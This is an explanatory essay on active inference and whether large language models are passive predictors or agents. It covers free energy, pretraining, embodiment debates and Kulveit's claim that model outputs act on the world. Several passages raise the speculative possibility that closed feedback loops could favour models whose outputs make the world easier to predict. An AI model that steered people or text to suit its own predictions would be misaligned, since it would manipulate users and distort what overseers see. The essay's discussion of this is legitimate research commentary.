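# Are Language Models Passive Predictors or Atypical Active Inference Agents?

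## Two ways to reduce prediction error, and how a language model is trained

Active inference is a theory that living things perceive, learn and act to reduce the mismatch between the sensory input they expect and the input they get. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed it since the mid-2000s, first to explain the brain and later to explain anything that keeps itself in existence. Large language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are neural networks trained to predict text. Because prediction is central to both, several researchers have asked whether the theory describes language models as well as animals.

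In active inference, an organism can reduce prediction error by changing what it expects or by acting on the world until its input matches its expectations. Training a language model clearly involves something like the first. The dispute is over whether language models also do something like the second.

### Surprise, generative models and free energy

*Prediction error* is the mismatch between what a system predicted and what it then observed. If a body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees Celsius and its receptors register 35, the error is two degrees. Errors about temperature and errors about words can't be compared in degrees, so the theory also uses a measure from information theory called *surprise*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system's model gave to what happened. An outcome with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, one with probability 1/2 has 0.69,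 and one with probability 1/100 has 4.6. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer the term "surprisal", since the quantity measures how atypical an input is, not a feeling of being startled.

Surprise depends on the model that assigns the probabilities. A *generative model* is a system's probabilistic model of how its inputs are produced, written p(o, s), where o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. It is the product of the prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each state before any observation, and the likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation if the world is in a given state. In the temperature example, s is the body's true core temperature and o is the signal from its receptors. Researchers call these distributions "beliefs", a technical term that includes what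 a reflex encodes as well as what a person thinks.

To work out surprise exactly, a system would have to add up p(o, s) over every state the world could be in, a sum that Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls "obviously intractable" for a brain. The theory therefore puts a substitute in its place, *variational free energy*:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

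Here q(s) is the system's current belief about the hidden state, and p(s|o) is the belief it would hold after the observation if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly to its own generative model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, − ln p(o), is the surprise. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise.

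Both terms in this expression contain quantities that the system cannot calculate. But *A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) shows that F is also the average, taken over q(s), of ln q(s) − ln p(o, s). This form needs only the current belief and the generative model, and the system has both.

A system can reduce free energy in two ways. It can hold the observation o fixed and change q, which shrinks the divergence, at best to zero, but leaves the surprise unchanged. Or it can act to change o, which lowers the surprise itself. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, list the use of this one quantity to unify perception and action among the theory's main innovations.

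### A body at 35 degrees

Suppose that a body's prior for its core temperature is a bell curve centred on 37 with a variance of 1, and that its receptors report the true temperature plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. (These numbers are illustrative.) If the receptors report 35 and the body's belief stays at its prior, free energy is 3.42.

Bayes' rule, giving equal weight to the prior and the receptors, puts the revised belief halfway between them, at 36, and free energy drops to 2.27. The divergence is now zero, so the remaining free energy is all surprise, and revising the belief further cannot reduce it. The body can reduce it by shivering. Once the core has warmed, the receptors read 37, and the belief has risen to match, free energy is 1.27, the lowest value this model allows.

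Now make the prior much narrower, with a variance of 0.01.

| Stage | Free energy, wide prior (variance 1) | Free energy, narrow prior (variance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors report 35, no response | 3.42 | 2.92 |
| Belief revised | 2.27 | 2.90 |
| Body warmed, receptors report 37 | 1.27 | 0.92 |

With the narrow prior, the best revised belief is 36.98 degrees, and adopting it reduces prediction error by almost nothing. Nearly all the possible reduction comes from warming up.

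Active inference represents wants as *prior preferences*, which are observations that an organism expects by its constitution and therefore acts to bring about. Evolution hard-wires some of them. The standard example is body temperature, which *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) also uses. The 2024 review by Pezzulo, Parr and Friston describes innate drives as highly precise (that is, narrow) priors. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) gives a more formal account, in which active inference merges the distribution a system predicts and the distribution it desires into a single reference function.

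In the theory, action responds to the gap between a signal and a prediction without first determining what caused it. If a body predicts a temperature of 37°C while its receptors signal 35°C, attributing the difference to faulty receptors would not stop the response, because the gap lasts as long as the signal does. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2015) describes bodily reflexes in these terms, with the outgoing nerve signal stopping when the feedback matches the prediction.

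Buckley and colleagues built a small simulation that separates the two ways of reducing prediction error. Their agent sits on a line near a heat source, senses a temperature of 20, and has a generative model in which temperature drifts by itself towards 4, although no such drift exists in its world. While the agent cannot move, the outcome depends on how much confidence it has in its senses. With high confidence, it estimates the local temperature correctly and in effect ignores its model. With equal confidence in its senses and its model, its estimate settles between 20 and 4, and free energy stops falling. At time 25 the simulation lets the agent move, and a simple rule adjusts its velocity in proportion to the remaining error and the local slope of temperature. Because of its false belief about drift, the agent moves away from the heat until it senses 4.

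### The boundary and the loop

Active inference separates an agent from everything else with a *Markov blanket*, the set of states through which the two influence each other. Internal states encode the agent's beliefs, and external states are what those beliefs are about. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which external states affect internal ones, and active states, through which internal states affect external ones. Given the blanket states, internal and external states carry no further information about each other.

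Buckley and colleagues place the boundary at the interface of the brain rather than at the skin, so the body counts as part of the environment. In the shivering example, the core temperature is an external state, the receptor signals are sensory states, and the nerve signals that make the muscles contract are active states.

This gives the *action-perception loop*, in which a system's actions change the world and the changes reach it as new observations. For shivering the loop takes minutes, but it can take much longer. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston point out that blood glucose may respond to a meal only minutes or hours later, which makes it hard to correct by simple feedback, or to tell which action had which effect. They propose that animals learn a generative model that links the early consequences of eating, such as a taste or a full stomach, to the later change in glucose, and use these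 early consequences to guide their actions.

This more deliberate kind of action requires an addition to the theory, because a plan has to be judged by observations that have not yet occurred. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives the usual version, in which perception minimises the variational free energy defined above and action minimises an *expected* free energy, averaged over the outcomes a plan would probably produce. Expected free energy favours plans that lead to preferred observations and plans that reduce uncertainty, so an active inference agent will explore as well as regulate. Kenny argues that expected free energy is unnecessary and that a single divergence can serve for both perception and action. Who is right makes little difference to the dispute about language models, but it is relevant that an active inference agent does not simply seek whatever is easiest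 to predict.

How much of this is true of brains is contested. Parr, in *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, acknowledges that critics call the underlying principle unfalsifiable. De Vries (2026), who favours the approach for engineering, makes only the general claim in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that systems that maintain themselves over time can, under suitable assumptions, be described "as if" they minimise free energy. That description may fit many things, so showing that it fits a language model would not show much. It is more informative to ask which of the two ways of reducing error a language model uses, and at what stage.

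### How a language model is made

The first and largest stage of building a language model is *pretraining*. Developers collect a large body of text, mostly from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. A training program then looks up the actual next token and computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. This loss is surprise as defined above, and the network needs no free-energy substitute for it because it computes each token's probability directly.

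Suppose the text reads "normal body temperature is about 37 degrees". If the network gives the token "37" a probability of 0.1 after "about", the loss at that point is 2.30. The program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If many such adjustments raise the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51. Before training, when the weights are random and all tokens are about equally probable, a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of roughly 10.8 per token.

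After scoring the prediction, the program moves to the next position and supplies the token that the text contains, whatever the network predicted. Even if the network had put nearly all its probability on "40", the next prediction would still start from "37", the token in the text. This matters for the dispute because other people wrote the text earlier, and nothing the network outputs during pretraining can change it.

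In the notation of free energy, a system facing surprise can change its current belief q, its generative model p, or the observation o. An animal changes all three, updating its beliefs about the present quickly and its model slowly as it learns. Pretraining changes p, and the network's internal activity also shifts as it reads a passage, which is something like a change in q. Both changes reduce error in the first way, by fitting expectations to the data. Pretraining never changes o, and the network has no active states with which to do so.

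Pretraining also doesn't give the network anything quite like an organism's narrow prior for a body temperature of 37 degrees. When a prediction disagrees with the text, training always changes the prediction to fit the text. Kenny observes that a language model's predictions depend on past context and the statistics of language, whereas an organism's depend on its history and on the further requirement that its future sensations be consistent with staying alive.

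After pretraining, a smaller round of training called *fine-tuning* turns a predictor of arbitrary text into a usable assistant. Part of it is more next-token prediction, on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers, human raters or a program score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike in pretraining, the answers the model produces influence its later training, though only narrowly, through their scores.

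The next stage is *deployment*, when people and other software use the model. The weights are usually fixed by then. A user's message goes in as tokens, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, and the surrounding software picks one and appends it to the text, which becomes the input for the next step. The model's output thus becomes part of its input, but only within that conversation. Outside the conversation, a person may publish the answer or act on it. This doesn't ordinarily change the model's weights, though developers may later collect the resulting text and train another model on it.

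The two sides disagree about this last possibility. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that generative AI learns passive models that, unlike an organism's, never have to control the sensory consequences of action, and so lack the basis for genuine understanding. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) reply that a language model's outputs are already actions, that their effects can enter the training text of later models, and that the difference from an organism is mostly that this feedback is slow and incomplete. If the feedback became fast and complete, a system trained to lower surprise would have both ways of lowering it, but no bodily state, such as temperature, to maintain. Would training then favour models whose outputs make the world, or at least the text written about it, easier to predict?

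## The argument that language models are passive predictors

In *Generating meaning*, Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston grant that brains and language models are both generative models that improve by predicting. They argue that the difference lies in how an organism acquires its model and what it uses the model for.

They argue that an organism learns its generative model by acting on its surroundings and predicting the results, so the model has to cover the sensory consequences of the organism's own actions. Acting also tests the model, because performing an action exposes wrong predictions about it. And much of what an organism does keeps it alive, so some outcomes matter to it and others don't. They conclude that generative AI systems, which do none of this, lack something "essential to the development of genuine understanding". The article's highlights,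 reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), describe what organisms gain by acting as "a core understanding and a sense of mattering". In the argument, the understanding comes from predicting and testing the results of actions, and the sense of mattering comes from having to stay alive.

### What acting adds to learning

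Whisking in rats is a simple example of a model that serves action. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Neural representation in active inference*, describe a simulated animal that sweeps its whiskers back and forth and predicts a touch when they are fully forward. It makes the next sweep wider if the predicted touch doesn't come, and narrower if it feels a touch it didn't predict. After a few sweeps, the width settles where the whiskers just reach the object. An observer can then infer the object's distance from the width of the sweep, although the model has no variable for distance or for objects.

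Proponents of the passive-predictor view use cases like this to argue that brains learn generative models to interact with the world, rather than only or mainly to understand it. So a model that an animal learned by acting may describe the world less completely than one that a machine learned from an encyclopedia, but it has the advantage that the animal checks it with every sweep of its whiskers.

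Acting can also settle questions that observation alone cannot. Suppose someone keeps a daily log of a barometer and the weather. A storm follows nine times in ten when the needle is low and one time in twenty when it is high. Two generative models fit this log equally well. In one, low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. In the other, the needle itself brings the storm. Each entry has the same probability under both models, so their surprise is the same, and a longer log of the same kind will never distinguish them.

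Now the person pushes the needle down by hand on a day of high pressure. The pressure model still gives a storm a probability of 0.05, while the needle model gives it 0.9. If the day stays dry, the surprise is 0.05 under the pressure model and 2.30 under the needle model, and the odds shift by a factor of 9.5 in favour of the pressure model. A second such day raises the factor to about 90. In this sense, an organism that intervenes tests its model in a way that a learner collecting only more of the same observations does not.

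But the log now contains the result of the test. Anyone who reads "pushed the needle down, stayed dry" can shift the odds by the same factor as the person who pushed it, without touching a barometer. The entry has to mention the push, since "needle low, dry" on its own would look like an ordinary exception. The person who pushed the needle could also choose a test to address her own doubts, while a reader depends on somebody else having run that test and written it down.

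### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence that acting matters comes from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair into a lighted carousel. One kitten could walk, and a linkage carried the other around with it. The two received equivalent visual stimulation, but only the walking kitten's view changed with its own steps.

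Held and Hein then tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws when it saw a surface approaching, blinked at an approaching object, and could tell the deep side from the shallow side of a visual cliff (a sheet of glass over a drop). The active kittens responded normally, while the passive kittens failed.

The kitten experiment is good evidence that acting adds something to learning, because it holds the input nearly constant and varies only who caused it. But it shows less than its reputation suggests. All three tests depend on the kitten moving in response to what it sees, and the passive kitten had missed only the link between its movements and what it saw. The tests don't measure whether it had learned how the scene itself behaves, such as which way the stripes on a wall will drift next. Applied to language models, the result suggests that a passive learner may predict well but act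 poorly, though it doesn't show that such a learner has no model of what it watched.

The carousel experiment also helps to separate three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that a language model's words have no grounded meaning, that nothing is at stake for it, and that it is not an agent. The passive kitten had plenty at stake, since it got hungry and cold like its partner, but it still couldn't use its eyes to place a paw. A chess program that learns by playing millions of games against itself is the opposite case, because it learns by acting and testing but has nothing at stake except winning, a goal its programmers set.

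The claim about grounded meaning depends on the premises about learning by acting and about testing. It would be much weaker if a system could get an equally good model from other people's records. The claim that nothing is at stake for language models depends only on the premise about staying alive. More interactive training would not refute it, and neither would proof that language models have excellent internal representations of the world.

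Defenders of the claim about agency support it in more than one way. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025), a commentary on the future of robotics, says that current models "cannot actively choose what to attend to, read or ignore" and that they have no intentions. The first point is accurate for pretraining, but the second needs more support, because the definitions of active states and prior preferences do not obviously restrict them to living things. Kulveit and colleagues focus on active states when they reply that a language model's passivity is a matter of degree.

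### Language first or the world first

By 2026 the argument had changed. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on robots and on the order in which a system learns things. Of the original five authors, only Pezzulo and Cisek contributed to it.

They define passive training as training in which others select and curate the data and the learner does not gather it by acting. Pretraining on internet text fits this definition exactly. They acknowledge that a more interactive stage can follow, in which a system engages with its environment or with people, but they add that it is typically much shorter than pretraining. Reinforcement learning from scored answers would belong to this stage. Its brevity alone is a weak objection, since a short stage could still change what a system does with everything it learned before.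 Their stronger point is that autonomous action comes late, after other people's data have already shaped the network.

Their example is a robot that hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To do this well, the robot has to know where the cup is, whether it can reach it, how to grip it, what the speaker wants and what would happen if the cup broke. They call this kind of knowledge a *world model*, which they define as a set of hidden states of the environment together with a model of how those states change, including in response to the agent's actions.

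Many current robot systems start with a language model. Developers take a network already trained on text and extend it to camera images and motor commands, which produces a vision-language-action model. According to the 2026 paper, people learn in the reverse order. A child handles things that break before learning the word "fragile", and then connects the word to what the child already knows about handling them.

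The authors can therefore answer the objection that people also learn a great deal passively, for example from books about places they have never seen. They argue that readers can do this because the words connect to a world model the readers built earlier by moving around. In the 2025 commentary, Pezzulo and colleagues make a similar point about a child who watches a parent or teacher. The child looks passive but is learning within a social situation in which the child has goals.

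Five kinds of neural circuit support the 2026 version. The richest example is navigation. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fire at many spots arranged in a regular hexagonal lattice. Together they form a map that the animal updates as it moves, and the same cells seem to help with non-spatial problems. In one experiment, rats pressed a lever to start a tone whose pitch kept changing and let go when it reached a target pitch. Cells that behave like place and grid cells in a maze also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were and then made judgements about them. Brain scans showed a six-fold pattern of activity in the entorhinal cortex, as a hexagonal grid would produce. These experiments are the best evidence in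 the 2026 version that abstract thought reuses the brain's navigation circuits, although the human scans show a pattern compatible with a grid and are not recordings from grid cells.

The other four examples are briefer.

- **Affordances**, or possibilities for action: one stream of the visual system specifies several actions that the animal could take now, such as reaching or climbing, while another stream and the frontal cortex help to select among them.
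- **Exploration:** the system that releases noradrenaline raises arousal and speeds up learning when there is something to find out.
- **Bodily regulation:** a further network estimates the body's needs, such as food, warmth and rest, anticipates them, and supplies signals of success and failure that nobody outside the animal has to define.
- **Telling self from world:** when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, or a prediction of the result, to its sensory areas. These damp down the expected sensations, so what remains is more likely to reflect an outside event.

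Bodily regulation bears on whether anything is at stake for the system. The copied command bears on agency, because a system needs some such mechanism to work out which changes it caused. Navigation, affordances and exploration bear on how a system gets its knowledge. All five describe how animals do these things, which is not evidence that a machine couldn't do them some other way.

Some biological findings also do not fit well with the premise that organisms learn by acting. The 2026 paper reports that grid-cell activity and some hippocampal sequences can appear before an animal has navigated anywhere. Action then aligns a structure that is already largely in place. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with fewer than 400 neurons, is a more extreme case. Researchers held a worm still, recorded 109 of its neurons, and found that their activity ran through patterns matching seven states of locomotion,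 such as moving forward, reversing and turning, although the worm got no feedback. The paper contrasts this with artificial networks, which begin in a blank state.

The contrast is fair, but it weakens the original premise. If much of what an animal knows about movement is innate, its own interventions explain less of its knowledge than the argument first implied. The animal inherits the results of its ancestors' actions and failures through its genes, and a language model also inherits the results of other beings' actions, through text.

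The later paper says it is unclear whether the mostly passive approach will ever run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learning may converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. It adds that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are fundamental and which are accidents of evolution, and that neurobiology does not offer engineers a precise enough method to follow. This position is considerably weaker, and easier to defend, than the 2024 claim that intervening on the world is essential to genuine understanding.

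### What would make anything matter to a machine

A separate group of researchers, in *enactive* cognitive science, bases its argument almost entirely on staying alive. They treat mind as something a living thing does in keeping itself alive. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how engineers could build an agent that is the source of its own values, needs and goals. Their paper predates ChatGPT and is about AI in general.

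They equate meaning with relevance. Anything a system knows might be relevant to what it does next, and it has no time to search through all of it. An organism doesn't face this problem in the same form because its needs already determine what in its surroundings helps or harms it. They argue that information, in the sense of a statistical correlation between a system's states and the world's, is never enough to make those states mean something to the system.

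They set two conditions. *Autonomy* requires a network of processes that keep one another running, like the reactions in a cell, and that would collapse if they stopped doing so. They call such a network precarious. *Adaptivity* requires the system to detect when it is drifting towards collapse and to change its relation to its surroundings in time to prevent it. A bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison meets both conditions.

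A language model does not have to maintain itself to keep existing. If an operator shuts down the computer, the file of weights stays intact, and a copy of it works just as well. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point in more detail, using three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. An agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing (individuality). It must have norms that follow from what it needs to survive (normativity). And it must be the source of its own behaviour, regulating its exchange with the environment more than the environment does (interactional asymmetry). A patient whom a nurse feeds and turns in bed meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the nurse is the agent in that exchange.

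ChatGPT fails every part of this standard. People and machines maintain it from outside. Its norms come from a loss function that engineers wrote. It responds to prompts, and the network retains nothing of what it processed once it finishes. *Transforming Agency* accepts that adding memory, planning and tools can make a model less reactive, but these additions don't help it meet the conditions of individuality or normativity, so it still falls short of the standard.

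That verdict depends on the standard for agency. *Transforming Agency* acknowledges that language models can easily count as agents under an older view of the mind, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world. The enactive papers offer a different account of what an action is, but they don't refute the older view. The two sides could therefore agree completely on how ChatGPT works and still disagree about whether it acts.

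Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply the enactive view to language. They argue that claims about what language models can do rest on two mistaken assumptions, that a language is complete and stable and that data can capture all of it. On their view, language is something people do together. A speaker at a job interview manages an awkward relationship with words, tone, pauses and things left unsaid, and most of this never gets into a transcript. They argue that models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness, three features of human language that they consider probably incompatible in principle with current designs. One of their examples is "algospeak", the substitute words people use online to get past automatic moderation, at the risk of losing an audience or an income if they get it wrong.

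The example is better evidence that a language model has nothing at stake than that it lacks knowledge. A model can learn from text what the substitute words stand for and why people use them, but it has no account to lose. A chatbot also participates in conversation in a thin sense, since it takes turns and responds to what the other person said. Birhane and McGann can deny that this counts only by appealing to precariousness, that is, by pointing out that nothing goes wrong for the chatbot if the conversation goes badly. The enactive case is therefore a strong argument that nothing matters to a language model, but it has little bearing on whether the model predicts the world correctly.

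It also does not rule out machines for which things would matter. Kiverstein and colleagues take seriously a proposal to build robots whose habits sustain themselves by being exercised, which would give the robots something of their own to preserve without a metabolism. They also warn that satisfying the mathematics of active inference is not enough to settle the question. Two swinging pendulums that influence each other satisfy it, because each can be described as inferring the state of the other. They call this "mere" active inference and distinguish it from the "adaptive" kind, in which a system selects actions by expected free energy. Aguilera and colleagues doubt that even this is enough, arguing that the mathematics applies only where system and environment influence each other symmetrically, whereas agency requires asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to conclude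 that the two approaches are incompatible. If Aguilera and colleagues are right, free energy cannot distinguish organisms from language models, and anyone who wants to distinguish them would have to rely on precariousness.

### World models learned from text

Kulveit and colleagues expect, based on active inference, that a network can acquire a model of the world just by predicting sequences, without learning by acting. According to the theory, reducing prediction error is enough for a system with sufficient capacity to learn complex representations. Text reflects the world, so a system that predicts text well should end up modelling some of what the text is about.

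The clearest experiment on this uses the board game Othello. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so legality depends on the whole position. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The moves it predicted were almost always legal. The researchers then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to identify the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes largely succeeded. When the researchers edited that activity to change a disc's colour in the network's representation of the board, its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal in the edited position. This indicates that the network used its representation of the board to predict moves.

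This fits the definition of a world model in Pezzulo and colleagues' 2026 paper fairly well. It has hidden states (the squares) and a model of how actions change them, though the actions are the players' moves, not the network's. It would still not be a *grounded* world model, because the paper uses that word only for knowledge that comes from lived interaction and is more than a distillation of passive input. By that definition, no system that learned only from text could be grounded, whatever experiments on it showed. The empirical question is whether the lack of grounding limits what such a system can do.

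Othello is a favourable case because a list of moves fixes the position exactly and there are only 64 squares to track. Ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers could see and feel. Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model to a person whose only sensory input is overheard conversation, which switches every few minutes to other speakers in other years. If this person hears a woman draw a sword and threaten heretics, the scene might be history, a fantasy story or somebody playing a video game. They suggest that some of the false statements models make are what we should expect from a learner with no fixed vantage point. On this account, jumbled input is part of a language model's trouble, and better-ordered text would help with that even if the model stayed passive.

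Passive observation of video can evidently also teach a system something about what actions do. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes Genie, a system that infers from unlabelled video a set of hidden actions that would account for the changes, and then lets a user steer new video by choosing among them. But *An Introduction to World Models* warns that an agent may not be able to bring about what a passive system predicts. Some predicted changes are physically out of reach, and several actions may lead to much the same outcome, so a prediction does not determine which action to take. Connecting Genie's inferred actions to commands that a real machine can carry out remains a challenge. Held and Hein's passive kittens had a comparable difficulty in using what they saw to guide their movements.

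The reply that people wrote the text, and that people do act, is strongest against the premise about testing. Human writing records many interventions and their outcomes, from laboratory reports to complaints about a recipe, and as with the barometer log, a reader can use the evidence without having produced it. Pezzulo and colleagues raise the issue in the 2025 commentary, asking whether a model generates its own meaning or takes it from books and the people who wrote them, and whether a book about carpentry enables an AI to know how to make a chair. A good carpentry book can teach the order of the steps, the reasons for them and what happens when a joint is too tight, but not how hard to push a particular chisel into a particular piece of oak. A model that learned from many such books could know a lot about chairs and still need practice to make one. It could make the same predictions whether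 that knowledge counts as borrowed meaning or as its own. The reply doesn't answer the claim about stakes, because a record of what mattered to other people doesn't make it matter to the reader.

The 2025 commentary also concedes that agency might be unnecessary if the data were large and diverse enough to contain every relevant contingency. It still suggests that a system that learns only from human data cannot go beyond what humans know and have expressed. This limit matters more in some subjects than in others. A new proof can follow from published axioms, so a passive learner could in principle find one that nobody has written down. But reading cannot answer a question like the one about the barometer if nobody has ever pushed the needle, so the learner has to find some way to push it.

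## The argument that a model's outputs are actions

On Kulveit and colleagues' view, a language model already acts on the world, and the main thing it lacks is a way to learn from the results. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether low air pressure or the barometer needle causes storms, and the chatbot suggests pushing the needle down by hand on a day of high pressure. The person does so, the day stays dry, and a write-up appears on the web. The language model behind the chatbot did not move the needle, but its output led to the experiment, and developers may later train another model on the write-up. Kulveit and colleagues would count the suggestion as an action.

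### Outputs as active states, training text as sensory states

The argument began in a forum post, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, which presents mainly Kulveit's ideas. Many AI safety researchers then described language models as *simulators*. On this view, a network that learns to predict text learns to imitate the processes that produce it, including the people who write it. Kulveit found no deep difference between a simulator and what neuroscientists call a generative model. The next token in the training text corresponds to a sensory input, and the training loss corresponds to prediction error.

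He did find three differences in what the two groups assumed about everything else. Researchers who spoke of simulators assumed that the system does not act on the world. Active inference usually assumes that learning, predicting and acting all run continuously, whereas developers train a language model and then deploy it. And active inference gives an organism prior preferences, which Kulveit calls "fixed priors". His argument is aimed at the assumption about acting. With the shivering animal for comparison, Kulveit and colleagues' mapping looks like this:

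| Kind of state | Shivering animal | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Beliefs encoded in the brain | Generative model encoded in the network |
| Active | Nerve signals that make muscles contract | Output text |
| External | Core temperature | People, software and events that text is about |
| Sensory | Signals from temperature receptors | Text in the training set |

Active inference treats the commands that move a body as predictions, so a language model's output can be a prediction of the next token and still count as an action. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a 2024 podcast interview, Daniel Filan suggested that perception and action must still differ, because the error has to travel from the eye to the brain to change beliefs, but from the brain to the hand to change the world. Kulveit replied that the difference lies at the edge of the body. He imagined muscles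 that cannot contract and only signal the position of the arm, so that the brain predicts those signals as it predicts any other sensation. If the muscles then gained a slight ability to shorten whenever their length differed from the prediction, the arm would begin to move toward the predicted position. The muscles would have become actuators, while the brain would be doing the same thing as before.

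A language model goes through a similar change when developers deploy it. The network still produces probabilities, as it did in pretraining, but software now turns them into text that somebody reads. So whether an output is an action depends on what the network is connected to, and Kulveit is right that nothing inside the network has to change.

The comparison with muscles is weaker in another respect. When a muscle shortens, its signal moves towards the prediction. A chatbot that tells someone a storm is coming does not make the storm more likely, and a reader who dislikes chatbots may do the opposite of what one recommends. Outputs clearly meet the formal definition of an active state, which requires only that internal states influence external ones through it, but this does not show that their influence tends to reduce prediction error. Kulveit and colleagues say only that models have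 "one open causal path" by which the world of text could come closer to their predictions.

In the forum post, Kulveit labels the claim that GPT has an actuator "Confident, borderline obvious", his account of how the loop might close "Moderately confident", and his predictions about what would happen if it did "Speculative".

### How outputs change the world

Kulveit and colleagues describe each token in a conversation as a micro-action and list four ways these actions could together change the text that later models read.

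The most direct pathway is publication, in which people put a model's text on web pages, where it can become training data. People also ask models for plans and carry them out, as the owner of the barometer did, and descriptions of what happened reach the web. In other cases, software uses a model's output to connect two programs or automate an office routine. The result may be a paid invoice or an altered database, which may never appear in public text. Finally, models influence how people think. Someone learns a concept from a chatbot and uses it in a conversation or an article a month later. The forum post adds a more extreme case, in which so many schools use the same model that people converge on much the same concepts.

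These pathways would teach a later model different things. Published output mostly gives it the earlier model's own words. A plan that somebody carried out gives it the result, which the earlier model did not have and could not have worked out. The pathway through people's plans therefore best answers Pezzulo and colleagues' point that organisms test their models by acting. But the test works only if a person carries out the plan properly, notices the result and writes it down. If the write-up mentions the needle but not the chatbot, a later model can learn that needles don't cause storms without learning that a model's suggestion led to the test.

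Other researchers had already studied some of these effects as feedback that amplifies bias or as *performative prediction* (prediction that changes the thing predicted). Kulveit and colleagues propose to treat them more broadly, as actions in the active inference sense. Their argument at this point requires only that some text comes back to the model, regardless of how much.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a dictionary, which plainly isn't an agent. Lexicographers record how people use words, readers consult the dictionary and adjust their usage, and the next edition records the adjusted usage. The dictionary's contents thus change the world, and that change affects the dictionary in turn, but if anyone acts here, it is the editors. A language model differs from a dictionary because it produces new text for situations nobody foresaw, and because a training program adjusts it without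 an editor approving each change. Those differences may be important, but they are not part of the definition of an active state, so the definition alone cannot show that a language model is more of an agent than a dictionary is.

### Whether acting requires a body

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that language models are embodied in the sense of being physically situated, which would answer a critic who says that only something with a body can act. They use a distinction from Simon McGregor, who asked in 2023 whether ChatGPT is really disembodied. He separates having a *tangible* body from being *physically situated*, which means interacting physically with some part of the universe. A language model has no limbs, but it runs on computers that put text on people's screens, and the people then do things in response.

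This shows little more than that a language model is part of the physical world, which is also true of a stone. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) accepts that chatbots run on racks of computers in data centres and still calls them disembodied. Humans and other animals interact in continuous time with a lasting, spatially extended world that they share with other embodied creatures, and they perceive and act through a body that is in one place. If Kulveit and colleagues' mapping is right, a language model acts in a great many conversations at once, but perceives during a training run that ended before any of them began.

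*Transforming Agency* states the objection more precisely. ChatGPT has no sensors that register changes in its physical surroundings, and no actuators that change its relation to those surroundings in a way that brings further sensory changes. A robot with motors but no sensors would also fail this test, so the test is about whether a system senses the effects of its actions and has little to do with whether anyone can touch it. Kulveit and colleagues agree that language models mostly lack this feedback so far. The two papers disagree more sharply about the training text, which *Transforming Agency* treats as a kind of body that the model has and Kulveit and colleagues treat as the model's sensory input.

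Other critics also care about more than whether a body is solid. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, see no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires. But Beaulieu and Kriegman define embodiment as a system's continual work on the function, design and integrity of its own body, including resistance to its own destruction. They think a program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking robot, but by their definition a file of weights that does nothing to preserve itself would not be. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, require grounding but not a body, which they think is sufficient for grounding but not necessary. On either account, a language model's lack of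 a tangible body settles very little.

### Three ways the loop could close

When a person moves a hand, what they see changes at once. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and that the effects of the previous model's outputs mostly did not reach the new one's training. They describe this loop from outputs to training as not closed, or at least not fast. In their view, it would close if a model's actions after deployment fed into the training of a later model, which they expected to happen in the near future by one or more of three routes.

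1. People publish a model's outputs on the internet, developers don't filter them out, and the next generation trains on them.
2. Developers collect users' conversations with a chatbot and fine-tune future versions of the same model on them.
3. Developers adopt continuous online learning, in which the model's outputs and the users' responses directly update its weights.

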